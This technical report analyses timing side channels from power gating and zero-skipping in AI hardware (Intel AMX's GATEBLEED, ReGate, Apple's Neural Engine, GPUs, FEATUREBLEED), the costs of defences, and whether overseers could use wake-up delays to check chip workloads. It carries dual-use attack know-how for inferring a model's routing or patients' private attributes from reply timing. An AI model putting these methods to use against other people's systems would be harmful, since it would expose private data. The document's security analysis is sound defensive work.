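2. Waking the unit takes long enough for software to notice.
3. A program's use of the unit depends on a secret.
4. The observer can run something on the same unit or time the results of the victim's work.

The model mostly determines whether use depends on a secret, because an early exit reduces matrix work on any chip. The other conditions depend on the hardware and on how its owner shares it.

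An observer who probes the unit also needs the victim's effect on its power state to last long enough to measure. If a unit loses power 0.1 microseconds after its last use, it will be off by the time another program runs, whatever the victim did. AMX is easy to probe because it powers down in steps over a period of up to 20 milliseconds.

### ReGate's three ways of gating a TPU

A neural processing unit (NPU) is a chip, or part of one, that specialises in running neural networks. Google's TPUs are the best-known large ones. According to Xue and Huang, current NPUs can't switch off idle components while running. If that's right, current NPUs don't meet the first condition, but NPUs using ReGate, the design Xue and Huang propose, would.

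In a simulator whose timings were checked against real TPUv4 chips, ReGate cut a busy chip's energy use by 8.5% to 32.8%, or 15.5% on average, and slowed the work by less than 0.5%. The matrix arrays account for only 8% to 14% of static energy, so ReGate also gates the on-chip memory, the vector units (which do arithmetic on rows of numbers), the controller for external memory and the links to other chips.

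Each matrix array is a grid of 128 × 128 small multipliers. Numbers enter at one edge and move to the neighbouring multipliers cycle by cycle, and ReGate sends a wake-up signal along the same route just ahead of them. Only the first multiplier's wake-up delay holds up the calculation, because the others wake while the calculation is already under way. Rows and columns at the edge of the grid stay off if they hold only zeros, as happens when a matrix is too small to fill the array.

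The external memory controller and the links between chips use idle detection, which cuts power after a set number of idle cycles, as AMX probably does. Idle detection suits these two components because they tend to stay idle for a long time.

The compiler, which translates a model into instructions for the chip, controls power gating for the vector units and the on-chip memory. It can usually determine in advance when each instruction will run, so it can calculate the idle periods and insert instructions that switch a component off and on again. It inserts them only if the idle period is longer than both the break-even time and twice the wake-up delay.

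Xue and Huang obtained the following delays by laying out the circuits with chip-design software.

| Component | Control in the full design | Wake-up delay | Break-even time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One multiplier in the matrix array | Follows the data | 1 cycle | 47 cycles |
| Whole matrix array | Not gated as a single block | 10 cycles | 469 cycles |
| Vector unit | Compiler | 2 cycles | 32 cycles |
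| 4 kilobytes of on-chip memory | Compiler | 10 cycles | 82 cycles |
| External memory controller | Idle detection | 60 cycles | 412 cycles |
| Links between chips | Idle detection | 60 cycles | 459 cycles |

### Which of the three would leak?

Nobody has built a ReGate chip or tested the design for timing leaks, so the answer has to come from the design itself.

Power gating controlled by the compiler should leak least. The compiler places the instructions that restore power at fixed points in the program, early enough that the component is ready when needed, so the delay doesn't add to the running time. The power schedule then depends on the program rather than on the data, unless the program has branches. Xue and Huang treat each branch as a separate fixed piece, so a model that chooses between experts or exits early would still follow a different power schedule on each path. But an observer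 who can time the model would notice the difference in work far more easily than a delay of two cycles.

Gating that wakes each multiplier only when data reaches it should also reveal little through timing, because every matrix multiplication starts with the same one-cycle delay, however long the array has been idle. But the zero detection makes power consumption depend on the weights, which could help an attacker who measures power.

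Idle detection is the method most likely to leak, because the delay depends on the time since the last use. Suppose a mixture-of-experts model sends data to another chip only when the router picks an expert stored there. The first transfer after a long gap would start 60 cycles late. That is 34 nanoseconds at 1.75 GHz, the speed of the chip that Xue and Huang mainly simulated. AMX's largest delay is almost 300 times longer. On the network in the NetLoki experiment, a remote attacker would need about 4 million readings to detect the 34-nanosecond delay, compared with about 50 for AMX's.

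In a conventional design, a local probe would also have to run work on a matrix array at almost the same moment as the victim. Xue and Huang also simulated such a design, in which every component uses idle detection, including each matrix array as a whole. It cuts the power to an array that has been idle for about 156 cycles, or 0.09 microseconds, which is a third of the break-even time. Two programs that take turns on the chip couldn't read each other's activity from the array, because it would lose power during the switch between them.

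The slowdowns also limit what a remote observer could learn, since gating can't delay a reply by more than it slows the program. The conventional version slowed programs by up to 4.6% and the full design by up to 0.44%. Gating would therefore delay a 10-millisecond job by at most 460 microseconds in the conventional version and 44 microseconds in the full design, and only the part of the delay that varies with a secret would leak information.

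Xue and Huang's security remarks on ReGate cover attackers who measure power but not attackers who measure time. They note that software can keep components switched on while the chip handles sensitive data, which would also prevent wake-up delays. Kalyanapu and colleagues see a larger danger. They liken the publication of ReGate and GATEBLEED at the same conference to publishing Spectre, the 2018 attack on processors' predictions, in 1981, when the research behind those predictions was new. The comparison is too strong for ReGate's full design, which hides most of its wake-up delays. It would be fairer for a chip that copied only ReGate's idle detection and had much longer delays.

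They also describe ReGate as a design for accelerators inside processor cores, but ReGate models separate chips. An ordinary program on the server's main processor doesn't share a separate chip's matrix unit, so an observer would need access to the accelerator itself.

*TOM* (2026), a proposed accelerator for language models on small devices, also uses a fixed schedule. It stores the weights in read-only memory and powers each layer only when needed, starting up the next layer's memory while the current layer runs. The order of the layers is known in advance, so powering them up adds no delay. A mixture of experts would complicate this, because the router chooses the expert while the model is running. The chip could power up every expert early, which would waste energy, or wait for the router's choice. Waiting would cause the same delay for every expert unless some were still on from the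 previous word, in which case a fast response would suggest that the router had picked the same expert again. TOM's memory reportedly powers up almost instantly, so any such leak would be small.

### Apple's Neural Engine

Apple's phones and computers contain an NPU called the Neural Engine, which meets several of the conditions. Apple has published little about it, but *Apple Neural Engine* (Bryngelson, 2026) describes it in detail, based on measurements and on reverse engineering Apple's software.

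The guide's chapter *Power and efficiency* describes five power domains in the M1 chip's engine. One contains the control circuits, and each of the other four contains a cluster of computing units. All five are off until a job arrives, and by default the computing clusters power down between jobs. The engine uses about zero watts when idle. *Inside the M4 Apple Neural Engine, Part 2*, a blog post by maderix, also reports zero idle power on the newer M4 chip.

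A test job took about 2.1 milliseconds when the engine was in steady use. After a pause of less than a second, the first job took 1.2 to 1.7 times as long. After a five-second pause, the first job took about 260 milliseconds and the next took 2.1 again. This wake-up delay of about 258 milliseconds is about 26,000 times AMX's largest delay, and a program could detect it with a clock that ticks only ten times a second.

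Restoring power to a circuit doesn't normally take a quarter of a second. The chapter attributes the delay to the computing clusters having switched off completely, but software may cause some of it, for example by restarting the engine's firmware or reloading the program and its weights. Researchers also attributed AVX2's delay to power gating at first, but later traced most of it to a voltage change.

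The delay matters to an attacker mainly if one program's job shortens another program's wait. If the delay comes from waking the engine, a recent job from any program will remove it for all of them. If it comes from reloading the observer's own model, another program's activity won't remove it. A simple test would be to leave the engine idle for five seconds, run a job from one program, and then time a job from a second. The published measurements don't cover this case.

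According to the guide's *Appendix E. Provenance*, programs on the M1 need no special permission to submit work to the engine. If the delay carries over between programs, any program on the computer could learn whether another had used the engine in the last few seconds. That might reveal that a user had just dictated a message or searched their photos, if those features run on the engine. With a five-second rest before each reading, an observer would get at most 12 readings a minute, far too few to follow a model's choices from word to word.

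### Matrix units in other processors

The accelerators most similar to AMX are the matrix units in other companies' processor cores. Arm has defined matrix instructions called the Scalable Matrix Extension (SME), and maderix notes that the M4's cores support them. Such a unit is idle most of the time on most computers, so its designers have the same reason to power gate it as Intel had with AMX.

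The AMX experiment, which timed one instruction after longer and longer waits, would work on these units with few changes. If the time rises in steps, a second program would have to check whether it measures the same steps. If several cores share a unit, the observer doesn't need to be on the victim's core, which removes one of the main obstacles to the attack on AMX.

The neural processors that Intel, AMD and Qualcomm build into laptop chips would need a slightly different test, because programs reach them through driver software instead of single instructions. The driver also takes time, so a delay of a few microseconds would be harder to see than on AMX, though a delay as long as the Neural Engine's would still be obvious.

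### GPUs

GPUs, originally designed for graphics, run most large AI models. An Nvidia GPU has dozens of cores called streaming multiprocessors. Each contains ordinary arithmetic units and "tensor cores" for multiplying matrices.

Gating an individual arithmetic unit in a GPU is difficult because its idle periods are so short. *Warped Gates* (Abdel-Majeed, Wong and Annavaram, 2013) simulated this on an older Nvidia design, assuming a wake-up delay of 3 cycles and a break-even time of 14 cycles. In one typical program, 83% of the idle periods were too short to trigger gating, and only 6.5% were long enough to save energy. The paper proposes grouping similar instructions so that the other units stay idle for longer, and keeping a gated unit off until the break-even time has passed. An instruction that arrives too early may therefore have to wait up to 14 cycles before the unit starts to wake,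 which would raise the largest delay from 3 cycles to about 17.

Measurements suggest that real GPUs gate larger blocks. *AccelWattch* (Kandiah, Peverelle et al., 2021) measured the power drawn by an Nvidia Volta GPU as small test programs activated more of the chip. Starting the first core also powered up parts that all the cores share, such as the L2 cache. Each core has 32 lanes, which each handle one thread, and starting the first lane powered up the parts that those lanes share. Each further lane powered up only its own arithmetic units. This is good evidence that the GPU switches idle cores and lanes off automatically. But *AccelWattch* measured power rather than delay, so the results don't show whether a program could detect a core waking.

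NVIDIA describes more recent gating in *NVIDIA RTX Blackwell GPU Architecture*, which covers its consumer graphics cards. These chips have several new levels of power gating, and a separate supply line lets them switch the GPU cores off even in the short gap between two frames of a game. NVIDIA says that deeper states take longer to enter and leave, as in AMX, but gives no wake-up times. Its professional RTX cards have the same gating feature.

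Some of these professional cards can be split between users. In the presentation *RTX 5090*, Blackstein (2025) says each partition of an RTX PRO 6000 has its own cores, memory and share of the cache. An observer in one partition therefore couldn't probe the cores in another. But if one supply line feeds the cores of all the partitions, it has to stay on while any of them is busy. The observer's first job after a pause would then be faster if a neighbour had been working. This leak would reveal only whether the neighbour was active, and nobody appears to have tested for it.

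Data-centre GPUs may be harder to read this way, because the observer's own program can keep the chip awake. *The Model Parking Tax* (2026) found that opening a connection to the GPU through CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, keeps the core clocks at full speed even if the program does nothing. It also cites monitoring of 756 GPUs in which power and clock speed were still raised after 34 minutes. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) distinguishes "deep idle", when no program is loaded, from the state in which a program is loaded but idle, when power can stay well above its baseline. An observer who keeps a program loaded to take readings would prevent deep idle. These findings concern clocks and total power, so individual cores might still lose power while a program is loaded, as they seem to on Volta.

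Attackers also have easier ways to get information out of a GPU. *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks* (2026) examines the part of each core that fetches data on Nvidia's V100, A100 and H100. By timing this unit, the researchers recovered complete 128-bit encryption keys and passed messages between separate programs. A single group of 32 threads could also slow another program's matrix multiplication by a factor of up to 563 on the H100. That slowdown comes from competition for the unit, not from power gating.

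### FEATUREBLEED

GPUs can also leak through energy-saving features other than power gating. *FEATUREBLEED* (Asher, Dizani and colleagues, 2026) used zero-skipping, in which hardware skips some of the work when a number is zero. THOR, from the same laboratory, relies on a similar effect.

FEATUREBLEED does not use power gating. The matrix unit stays powered throughout, and its timing depends on the numbers it multiplies, not on how long it has been idle.

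The target is a service that looks up private information before it runs a model. For example, an insurer might send a patient's ID to a hospital's decision system, which retrieves the patient's record, feeds it to a model and returns only a recommendation. The record affects how many zeros appear inside the network, partly because the common ReLU function turns every negative number into zero, and more zeros make the reply faster. In one dataset, records with one surgical procedure code produced 4% more zeros than records with another, and the model processed them faster.

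The attacker sends many queries about people whose records are known and trains a classifier on the reply times, the model's answers and any harmless details the attacker has. The classifier then guesses a new person's private attribute from the reply to a query about them. The attacker doesn't need to run a program on the server.

Asher and colleagues tested this on hospital records from Texas, using Intel's AVX units, AMX and an Nvidia A100 GPU. The table shows how often the classifier was right.

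| Private attribute | AVX | AMX | A100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical procedure (10 kinds) | 61.0% | 61.1% | 70.3% |
| Sex | 58.2% | 61.6% | 66.3% |
| Ethnicity | 74.6% | 74.9% | 80.1% |
| Race | 23.2% | 20.9% | 43.6% |
| Source of admission | 41.4% | 43.8% | 50.9% |

Asher and colleagues report 70% accuracy in identifying the procedure, compared with 10% for random guessing. They don't test a classifier that gets the same information without the reply times, so some of the accuracy could come from the model's answers or the harmless details. The figure for ethnicity is especially hard to interpret, since always naming the largest group might also score well.

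The paper's largest reported advantage over guessing is 98.87 percentage points, for Caesarean sections. Accuracy there was 98.98%, about 89 points above the 10% expected from guessing. The 98.87 figure comes from a rescaled measure in which guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 100.

The evidence for a timing effect is stronger than these accuracy figures. Asher and colleagues found that timing depended on the data on both AMX and the A100, with the clock speed fixed. The average difference for the A100's matrix instruction was 10,000 cycles. Intel and Nvidia confirmed the findings and recommended software defences. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey, describes an earlier timing attack that predicted a network's answers from the time its hardware saved by skipping zeros.

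The timing differences between private attributes were typically 20,000 to 30,000 cycles for a whole reply, about the same size as GATEBLEED's largest delay of 20,000 cycles. On the network in the NetLoki experiment, an attacker would need some 20 to 50 readings to detect either signal. Asher and colleagues call their differences roughly a hundred times larger than the 50 to 400 cycles they attribute to earlier remote attacks, but they are wrong to include GATEBLEED among those attacks.

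Asher and colleagues propose padding the response time by holding every reply until the longest possible running time has passed, which slowed the service by 7.24% on average. This hides the number of zeros from someone who can only time the reply. But on a server with AMX, a program on the same core could still detect the wait from the wake-up delay, as it can with a padded early exit.

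## How can the leak be closed, and what does that cost?

The leak closes if the matrix unit's wake-up delay no longer depends on what another program did. Engineers can hold the unit in one power state, reset it whenever the core switches programs, make the model use it the same way for every input, or keep untrusted programs off the core.

Most of these defences stop only some observers. A same-core observer times probes on the core that runs the model. An in-process observer uses the magnifier, which works inside a single program and enlarges some other small delay. A remote observer times the server's replies. The cost of added multiplications comes from a conference poster by Kalyanapu and colleagues, and the other costs in this table come from the 2025 paper by Kalyanapu and colleagues.

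| Defence | Same-core observer | In-process observer | Remote observer | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always warm | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Up to 12% more power |
| Always cold | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | 35% more run time |
| Reset at each context switch | Stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped | From under 2% to 11.6% more power and 30% more run time |
| Multiplications added by the compiler | Partly stopped | Not stopped | Partly stopped | 8% to 12% more power |
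| Running every expert | Can't see the router's choice | Not stopped | Can't see the router's choice | Up to 8 times the run time (estimate) |
| No shared cores | Stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not measured |

### Holding the unit in one state

If the unit never powers down, every multiplication takes about 50 cycles, regardless of who used the unit before. Programs also run slightly faster because they never wait for it to power up. However, keeping it on increases power use by 2.59% to 12.33%, depending on the state maintained, as Kalyanapu and colleagues report in their letter on NetLoki.

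The lower figure matches the difference between the processor's power in the warm state and in cold state 4:

$$\frac{142.08 - 138.49}{138.49} = 2.59\%$$

On the same baseline, a 12.33% increase is about 17 watts per processor, or 150 kilowatt-hours a year. Part of that may be power used by the multiplications that the researchers ran at least 6% of the time to keep the unit on. A chip with a built-in setting to leave the unit on wouldn't need those multiplications, so its power use might rise by well under 12%.

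Intel could add such a setting through microcode, the low-level code that controls how a processor carries out instructions. Keeping the unit warm from the operating system would be much harder. It takes one multiplication about every 830 cycles, or 2.4 million a second on each core, and an operating system can't interrupt programs that often, so the programs would have to include the extra multiplications.

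The always-cold defence makes every multiplication wait the full 10 microseconds. It needs no extra power, but Kalyanapu and colleagues measured a 35% increase in run time. That figure can't apply to a model that multiplies matrices continuously. A busy unit finishes one multiplication every 16 cycles, so waiting 10 microseconds, or 20,000 cycles, before each one would make it about 1,250 times slower. A 10-microsecond delay adds 35% only if it occurs about once every 28 microseconds. The test program must have used the unit rarely, or only the first multiplication in each burst had to wait.

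Between these extremes, holding the unit in cold state 1 increased power use by 8.1% and running time by 2.5%, while cold state 2 increased power use by 5% and running time by 11.1%. The slowdown in cold state 2 is also consistent with a program that wakes the unit about once every 27 microseconds. A program that wakes it more often would slow down more.

An intermediate state closes the leak only if every multiplication has the same delay. If the unit is merely prevented from going deeper than cold state 1, a probe would still take 50 cycles after recent use and 600 otherwise, a difference that a program on the same core can easily detect.

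### Conflicting costs for the fixed states

A chart in the 2026 article by Kalyanapu and colleagues gives quite different overheads. Each state has one for power and one for run time.

| State | 2025 paper, power | 2025 paper, run time | 2026 chart, both overheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 12% | None | 0% and 0% |
| Cold 1 | 8.1% | 2.5% | 5% and 2% |
| Cold 2 | 5% | 11.1% | 12% and 4% |
| Cold 3 | Not given | Not given | 22% and 9% |
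| Cold 4 | None | 35% | 33% and 16% |

In the paper, a colder state saves power but adds time, while the chart shows it increasing both. The paper's version makes more sense because a block leaks less current when its supply is cut. The chart might show energy per job, which can rise if the job takes longer, but it is labelled as power. The chart also conflicts with the article's text, which says the always-cold defence increases run time by 35% and the always-warm defence increases power use by 2% to 12%.

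The first row of the chart probably describes the factory setting, not a unit locked in the warm state. The article marks that row as closing none of the channels, but its text says a warm lock closes the leak.

The article also rates the intermediate states by how many channels they close, and lists cold state 1 as a partial defence against attacks on models but no defence against the magnifier or the remote attack. Those ratings would make sense for a unit that can still move between states. If every multiplication took the same time, an observer would learn nothing from the timing, whichever state the designers chose.

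### Resetting the unit between programs

A context switch happens when the operating system stops one program on a core and starts another. If the unit powers down completely at each switch, a probe on the same core always takes about 20,000 cycles, whatever the model computed beforehand.

In their paper, Kalyanapu and colleagues measured increases of less than 2% in both power and run time below 10 switches a second. Near 1,000 switches a second, power rose by 11.6% and run time by 30%. Their 2026 article gives a power increase of 2% to 9% for 10 to 500 switches a second, which they call typical. These figures are compatible with the paper's, although the article's chart shows only the low end, 2% for both power and run time.

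Wake-up delays alone can't explain the 30%. Even if every switch forces the next program to wait the full 10 microseconds, the lost time is only

$$1{,}000 \text{ per second} \times 10\ \mu\text{s} = 1\%$$

The measured slowdown works out to 300 microseconds per switch. That figure probably includes other delays, perhaps from the way the researchers powered the unit down, so a reset built into the chip could be much faster.

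A reset does nothing against the magnifier, because all the magnifier's steps run inside one program with no switch between them. It doesn't reliably stop NetLoki either, because one server program can handle both of the attacker's requests, and the signal survives unless the core switches to something else between them.

The paper and the article disagree about whether the operating system can carry out the reset alone. The paper proposes that the operating system issue TILERELEASE "or similar reset instruction" at each switch. According to the article, software alone can't reach the unit's power controls, so the defence needs changes to both the hardware and the operating system.

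The article is probably right. TILERELEASE gives up the tile registers, which saves the operating system from storing 8 kilobytes of data at a context switch, but that doesn't mean it cuts power to the multiplier. Neither account reports a direct test. A simple test would be to run a multiplication, issue TILERELEASE, set up the tiles again and time a second multiplication. If the second took about 50 cycles, the multiplier had kept its power.

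An operating system could warm the unit by running one multiplication on it at every switch between programs, so that the next program always starts with a warm unit. This would take at most 10 microseconds per switch, or 1% of the time at 1,000 switches a second. The operating system would also have to make every switch take the same time, because the warming multiplication takes longer when the unit is cold. A small timing difference might remain if the unit's clock were still speeding up. In their letter, Kalyanapu and colleagues suggest warming the unit before a secure enclave runs, but nobody appears to have tested the idea for ordinary programs.

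### Changing the model's work

A compiler can add matrix multiplications to the parts of a program that would otherwise leave the unit idle. After an early exit, for example, the program can run them in place of empty instructions. If the padding lasts 250 microseconds, keeping the unit warm takes about 600 multiplications, which occupy roughly 6% of that time. This is far less work than computing the skipped layers.

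On their poster, Kalyanapu and colleagues describe this defence as partial. It protects only recompiled programs, and only where the compiler recognises that a secret controls the matrix work. An observer can still see when the model is running, and an attacker can still use the magnifier in their own program.

Running every expert also hides the router's choice, but it adds more overhead. In an example from Kalyanapu and colleagues, a model normally runs two of its 16 experts. Running all 16 takes eight times as much expert computation, but total computation grows by a smaller factor because the model's other layers run only once either way.

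Padding the smaller expert with dummy work can hide the choice from probes, which distinguish experts by the amount of work they do, and it takes less computation than running both experts. In the experiment with experts of 24 and 16 layers, running both would take 40 layers for every input, while adding eight layers' worth of dummy work to the smaller expert would take 24. Experts of equal size, like those in Mixtral, need no padding.

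The simplest defence for an early-exit model is to turn early exit off. Suppose half of all inputs leave a 24-layer model after layer 12. The average input then uses 18 layers, so running all 24 means computing a third more layers. Kalyanapu and colleagues suggest that developers of sensitive models may have to avoid early exit and mixtures of experts, or limit them to low-risk uses.

### Keeping customers on separate cores

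A cloud provider can stop the same-core attack by giving each core to one customer at a time. If multithreading is on, both of the core's threads should go to that customer.

The cost of dedicating cores depends on how much the provider relies on sharing them, and Kalyanapu and colleagues didn't measure it. A provider that already dedicates its cores would have no added cost. If a provider shares them now, dedicating a core to a customer who keeps it busy 30% of the time would leave up to 70% of the core's capacity unused. This could cost far more than a reset, especially for small services that run only occasionally.

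The provider also has to clear the unit's state when a core passes from one customer to another. A 20-millisecond pause without matrix work would be enough, since the unit then reaches cold state 4. Giving each customer separate cores doesn't protect them from a malicious program in their own account, such as a tampered library, and it doesn't hinder remote timing attacks.

### Why familiar defences miss the signal

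Many defences against other attacks don't affect the matrix unit's power state. Hiding a model's confidence scores comes too late, because the unit has already been idle or busy by then. The unit can still power down when the core's frequency is locked, and the observer and the model can still take turns on the core when multithreading is disabled. Cache defences and limits on power readings don't help, since the observer needs only a clock and an instruction that doesn't touch memory. A coarser clock makes the observer take more readings. Differential privacy in training can weaken a membership test, but it doesn't remove the wake-up delay.

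NetLoki depends on a speculative read, which a developer can block with LFENCE, an instruction that makes the processor finish earlier work before it continues. Placed right after the program checks the requested position, an LFENCE would stop the read, so the matrix unit could not leak the secret. This fix doesn't change how the unit manages its power. Kalyanapu and colleagues also rule out defences against speculative execution, including LFENCE, but this is correct only for the same-core attack, which involves no speculation.

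### Secure enclaves

SGX enclaves shield a program's memory but not the power state of the matrix unit, so they don't hide the signal. Some of the other defences are also useless for enclaves, because an attacker who controls the operating system, as may be the case here, can place a probe on the right core, decide when the enclave runs and skip any reset. A provider's promise not to share cores gives little protection to a customer who uses an enclave because they don't trust the provider.

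In their letter, Kalyanapu and colleagues propose adding a step that warms the unit to EENTER and EEXIT, the instructions that enter and leave an enclave. That may not be enough, because the operating system can also interrupt an enclave at almost any moment, and the processor then leaves it without running EEXIT. A complete fix would have to cover interruptions too, and it would have to be in the processor, where a hostile operating system couldn't disable it. A blunter option, also mentioned in the 2025 paper, is to turn AMX off inside enclaves.

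### Can software detect the attack?

Some security tools try to catch hardware attacks by watching performance counters, which record events inside the processor such as cache misses and wrong predictions. Kalyanapu and colleagues tested three of these tools, EVAX, PerSpectron and RHMD, after retraining them on 100 million samples. One of those colleagues, Mirbagher Ajorpaz, had led the work on EVAX and PerSpectron. The table shows how often each tool detected each attack.

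| Attack | RHMD | PerSpectron | EVAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacky Racers | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| NetSpectre | 94% | 95% | 97% |
| Binoculars | 85% | 97% | 98% |
| Flush+Flush | 72% | 87% | 99% |
| Microscope | 63% | 78% | 80% |
| GATEBLEED | 6% | 9% | 10% |

In the 2026 article, Kalyanapu and colleagues offer four reasons for the low detection rates. Other attacks reset the hardware by doing something unusual, such as repeatedly emptying a cache, whereas GATEBLEED only waits. It also needs few repetitions. The detectors weren't designed to look for misuse of power-saving features. Finally, the processor has only one counter for AMX, which records how many cycles the unit was busy, and adding that counter didn't improve detection.

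These reasons are plausible, but the detection rates are hard to interpret because the comparison leaves out the detectors' false alarm rates. If a detector that catches 10% of attacks also flagged 10% of harmless programs, it would be no better than chance at telling them apart.

The test probably involved NetLoki, not the attacks on models. In their letter, Kalyanapu and colleagues report that they retrained the same three detectors on 100 million counter readings from NetLoki, and that the attack still leaked a full character before any alarm, which takes two minutes at 15 seconds per bit. An observer who times several probes for every query to a model might leave a different trace. A program that repeatedly runs one isolated matrix multiplication is also unusual, so a detector built to find that pattern might do better.

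### Was Lenovo's update a deliberate fix?

In June 2024, a month after Kalyanapu and colleagues finished reporting the leak to Intel, Lenovo released firmware version 3.20 (build ESE126H) for the servers the researchers had used. Firmware is the software that starts a server and configures its processor. After the update, the two deepest cold states were gone.

The researchers give differing accounts of whether Lenovo intended this. In their March 2025 letter, they say the update "inadvertently mitigates" the worst versions of the attack. In the paper published later that year, they call it a firmware mitigation, and in their poster, Kalyanapu and colleagues say their disclosure to Intel led to it.

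Public records fit the first account better. CIRCL's *GHSA-X9Q5-M7GX-RF9W* (2024), an entry in a public vulnerability database, reports that the same build fixed an unrelated flaw. Lenovo had found that flaw in an internal audit, and it could let an attacker who already had high privileges run their own code.

Lenovo's *Multi-vendor BIOS Security Vulnerabilities (September, 2024)* (2024) covers that flaw and 18 others. Its descriptions don't mention AMX or power gating. One flaw involves the interface that reports a processor's power use, but that would be relevant to an attacker who reads power use, not one who times instructions. Lenovo thanks two people for reporting other flaws and doesn't name the NC State group. Intel's *Advisory Guidance* lists security problems and recommended fixes, but Intel doesn't appear to have published an advisory on GATEBLEED.

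An unannounced fix is still possible. Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9.5 removes the same two states, which suggests a common cause. That cause may be Intel's microcode, since both firmware and operating systems can install it. If Intel changed the unit's power management in microcode, servers from other manufacturers may have the change too. Comparing the microcode versions before and after each update would test this, but nobody has published such a comparison.

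The accounts also differ on what the update removed. The paper and the letter say that it mitigates attacks using stages "3, 4, or 5". Since there are only five states, this numbering must start with the warm state, so cold state 2 would be among those affected. But Kalyanapu and colleagues say in their slides that only the last two stages disappeared, leaving three, and the 2026 article agrees. The article also describes the update as a firmware version of the context-switch reset. That can't be right if the attacks on models still work, as both the slides and the article say, because a reset would stop them.

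After the update, an attacker on the researchers' network could still detect cold state 2 by taking about 11 times as many readings. The claim in the slides that the update stops the remote attack, because network delays now outweigh the wake-up delay, is therefore too strong.

### How urgent is a fix?

Mirbagher Ajorpaz argues in the NC State news release that an effective fix requires redesigned hardware, which takes years to reach customers. The release describes the costs of microcode and operating-system defences as "unacceptable in production AI deployments".

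The group's 2026 article is much less pessimistic than the news release. It recommends the context-switch reset as "affordable and effective" and says that the power overhead is well within what security-sensitive users usually tolerate. The measurements support this view for cores that rarely switch programs. They support the news release only for cores that switch hundreds of times a second or for defences that run continuously, and even then the published overheads may be overestimates.

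A redesign could reduce the overhead of closing the leak. Kalyanapu and colleagues propose a control that lets the operating system or compiler choose between keeping the unit warm, resetting it at each switch and making every use equally slow. A bank could then keep the unit warm for a sensitive model, while a web server kept the normal power savings. Alternatively, the compiler could schedule the power gating, as in ReGate, so that the unit's state follows a fixed plan instead of depending on its recent use.

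For most AI services, though, the risk looks small. The successful attacks on models all used small networks and an observer on the same core. A service whose provider doesn't share cores has already blocked that observer. The remote attack needs vulnerable code that nobody has reported finding in real software. The news release calls the work a proof of concept and says the attacker needs access to the server. An operator in this position has little reason to pay 12% more for power.

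The case for action is stronger for services that run strangers' programs on the same core, particularly if they use early exit or experts of unequal size on private data. These services could move sensitive models to separate cores without waiting for Intel. Enclave users can't rely on separate cores, because the party they want protection from may control the server. For them, the researchers are right that the fix has to come from the processor, although a microcode update might be enough if Intel can make the unit's state the same every time an enclave stops running.

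## Could an overseer use wake-up delays to watch what a chip runs?

The wake-up delays that help an attacker might also help a legitimate overseer learn whether a machine is doing AI work, and what kind, without reading the model or its data. A cloud provider may suspect that a customer is running AI on servers rented for something else. An auditor may want to confirm a company's account of how it uses its hardware. A treaty inspector may need to know whether a data centre is training a model that an agreement forbids.

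*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a scheme in which a developer declares whether each job is training a model or running a finished one (inference). Inspectors check these declarations and look for large undeclared jobs. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) describes the basic task as distinguishing training, inference and non-AI work without access to the operator's software.

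No published proposal or test appears to use wake-up delays to watch what a chip runs. In the closest work, *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) also time small jobs to find out how busy a chip is. They give a GPU puzzles to solve while it runs a language model. The puzzles take longer when the model is larger, because the two compete for the same circuits. This slowdown does not involve power gating, and it is the opposite of the effect in AMX, where recent activity makes a probe faster. Monfared and colleagues have not measured how often their method would raise a false alarm or miss a real job.

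### Why it is tempting

An inspector could read the operator's code. This needs little new technology, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes the privacy and security concerns. Secure areas of a chip might one day confirm facts about a job without revealing its contents. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that Heim and colleagues consider detailed checks of this kind "currently not possible without directly observing customer code or data".

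A probe of the matrix unit does not access the model's memory or need help from the program it observes. It returns one of five levels, which is at most 2.3 bits. Co-author Azam Ghanbari says in the NC State news release that the group monitored the accelerator with "a custom program that requires no permissions".

The signal can also be detected across boundaries that block most other tools. Kalyanapu and colleagues saw all five levels inside SGX enclaves, and they say the delay is visible across virtual machines, the simulated computers in which cloud customers usually run their software. The evidence for enclaves is stronger. One of the seven demonstrations on the project page runs in an enclave, and none runs in a virtual machine.

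### At most about 50 readings a second

Each probe wakes the unit, so a monitor has to wait about 20 milliseconds between probes to start each one from cold state 4. That allows at most about 50 readings a second on each core. These figures are estimates, because nobody has published the exact idle time at which the last step occurs. Every core has its own matrix unit, so a processor with 28 cores would need a monitor on each of them, for a total of 1,400 readings a second. The load would be small, because a probe takes at most 10 microseconds. Fifty probes a second would use at most 0.05% of a core's time, plus the time it takes to switch between programs.

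Each reading shows only how recently the unit was used, not how much it was used or who used it. Shorter waits would allow more readings, but the operating system also limits them. Kalyanapu and colleagues report that a core's threads don't share the matrix unit, so a monitor probably can't watch from one thread while a model runs on the other. The monitor would have to take turns with the model, and only its first probe in each turn would show the state the model left the unit in.

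Averaging many readings helps. If a share q of n independent readings is fast, the standard error of that share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}}$$

One minute at 50 readings a second gives 3,000 readings. If they came at random moments, they would estimate how often the unit is in use with a standard error of at most 0.9 percentage points. But the operating system often switches programs when one stops to wait for data or for the next request, and by then the unit may have started to power down. A busy model could therefore look less active than it is.

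### Telling AI from other work

Many ordinary programs multiply matrices. An online shop may use AMX to recommend products, and a photo service may use it to sort pictures. Both uses are AI in a broad sense, but neither is likely to interest a treaty inspector.

The monitor would therefore need a baseline of how each type of server normally behaves, so that it can flag departures. Even then, false alarms could outnumber real ones. Suppose that 10 out of 10,000 cores are running forbidden work, and that the monitor catches all 10 but also flags 1% of the others. It would raise about 110 alarms, 100 of them false.

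An overseer relying on wake-up delays could also miss AI work on an honest operator's machine. A chatbot running on ggml with a single user might leave the unit powered down, and a model stored as 32-bit numbers in llama.cpp would too.

Distinguishing training from inference would be harder still. Gargiulo and Kulp divide a training step into a forward pass, a backward pass and an optimizer update, which changes the model's weights. Inference has only the forward pass. The forward and backward passes consist mostly of matrix multiplication and would keep the unit warm. The update mainly moves data to and from memory, so the unit might cool during each update, and training could then show up as regular pauses.

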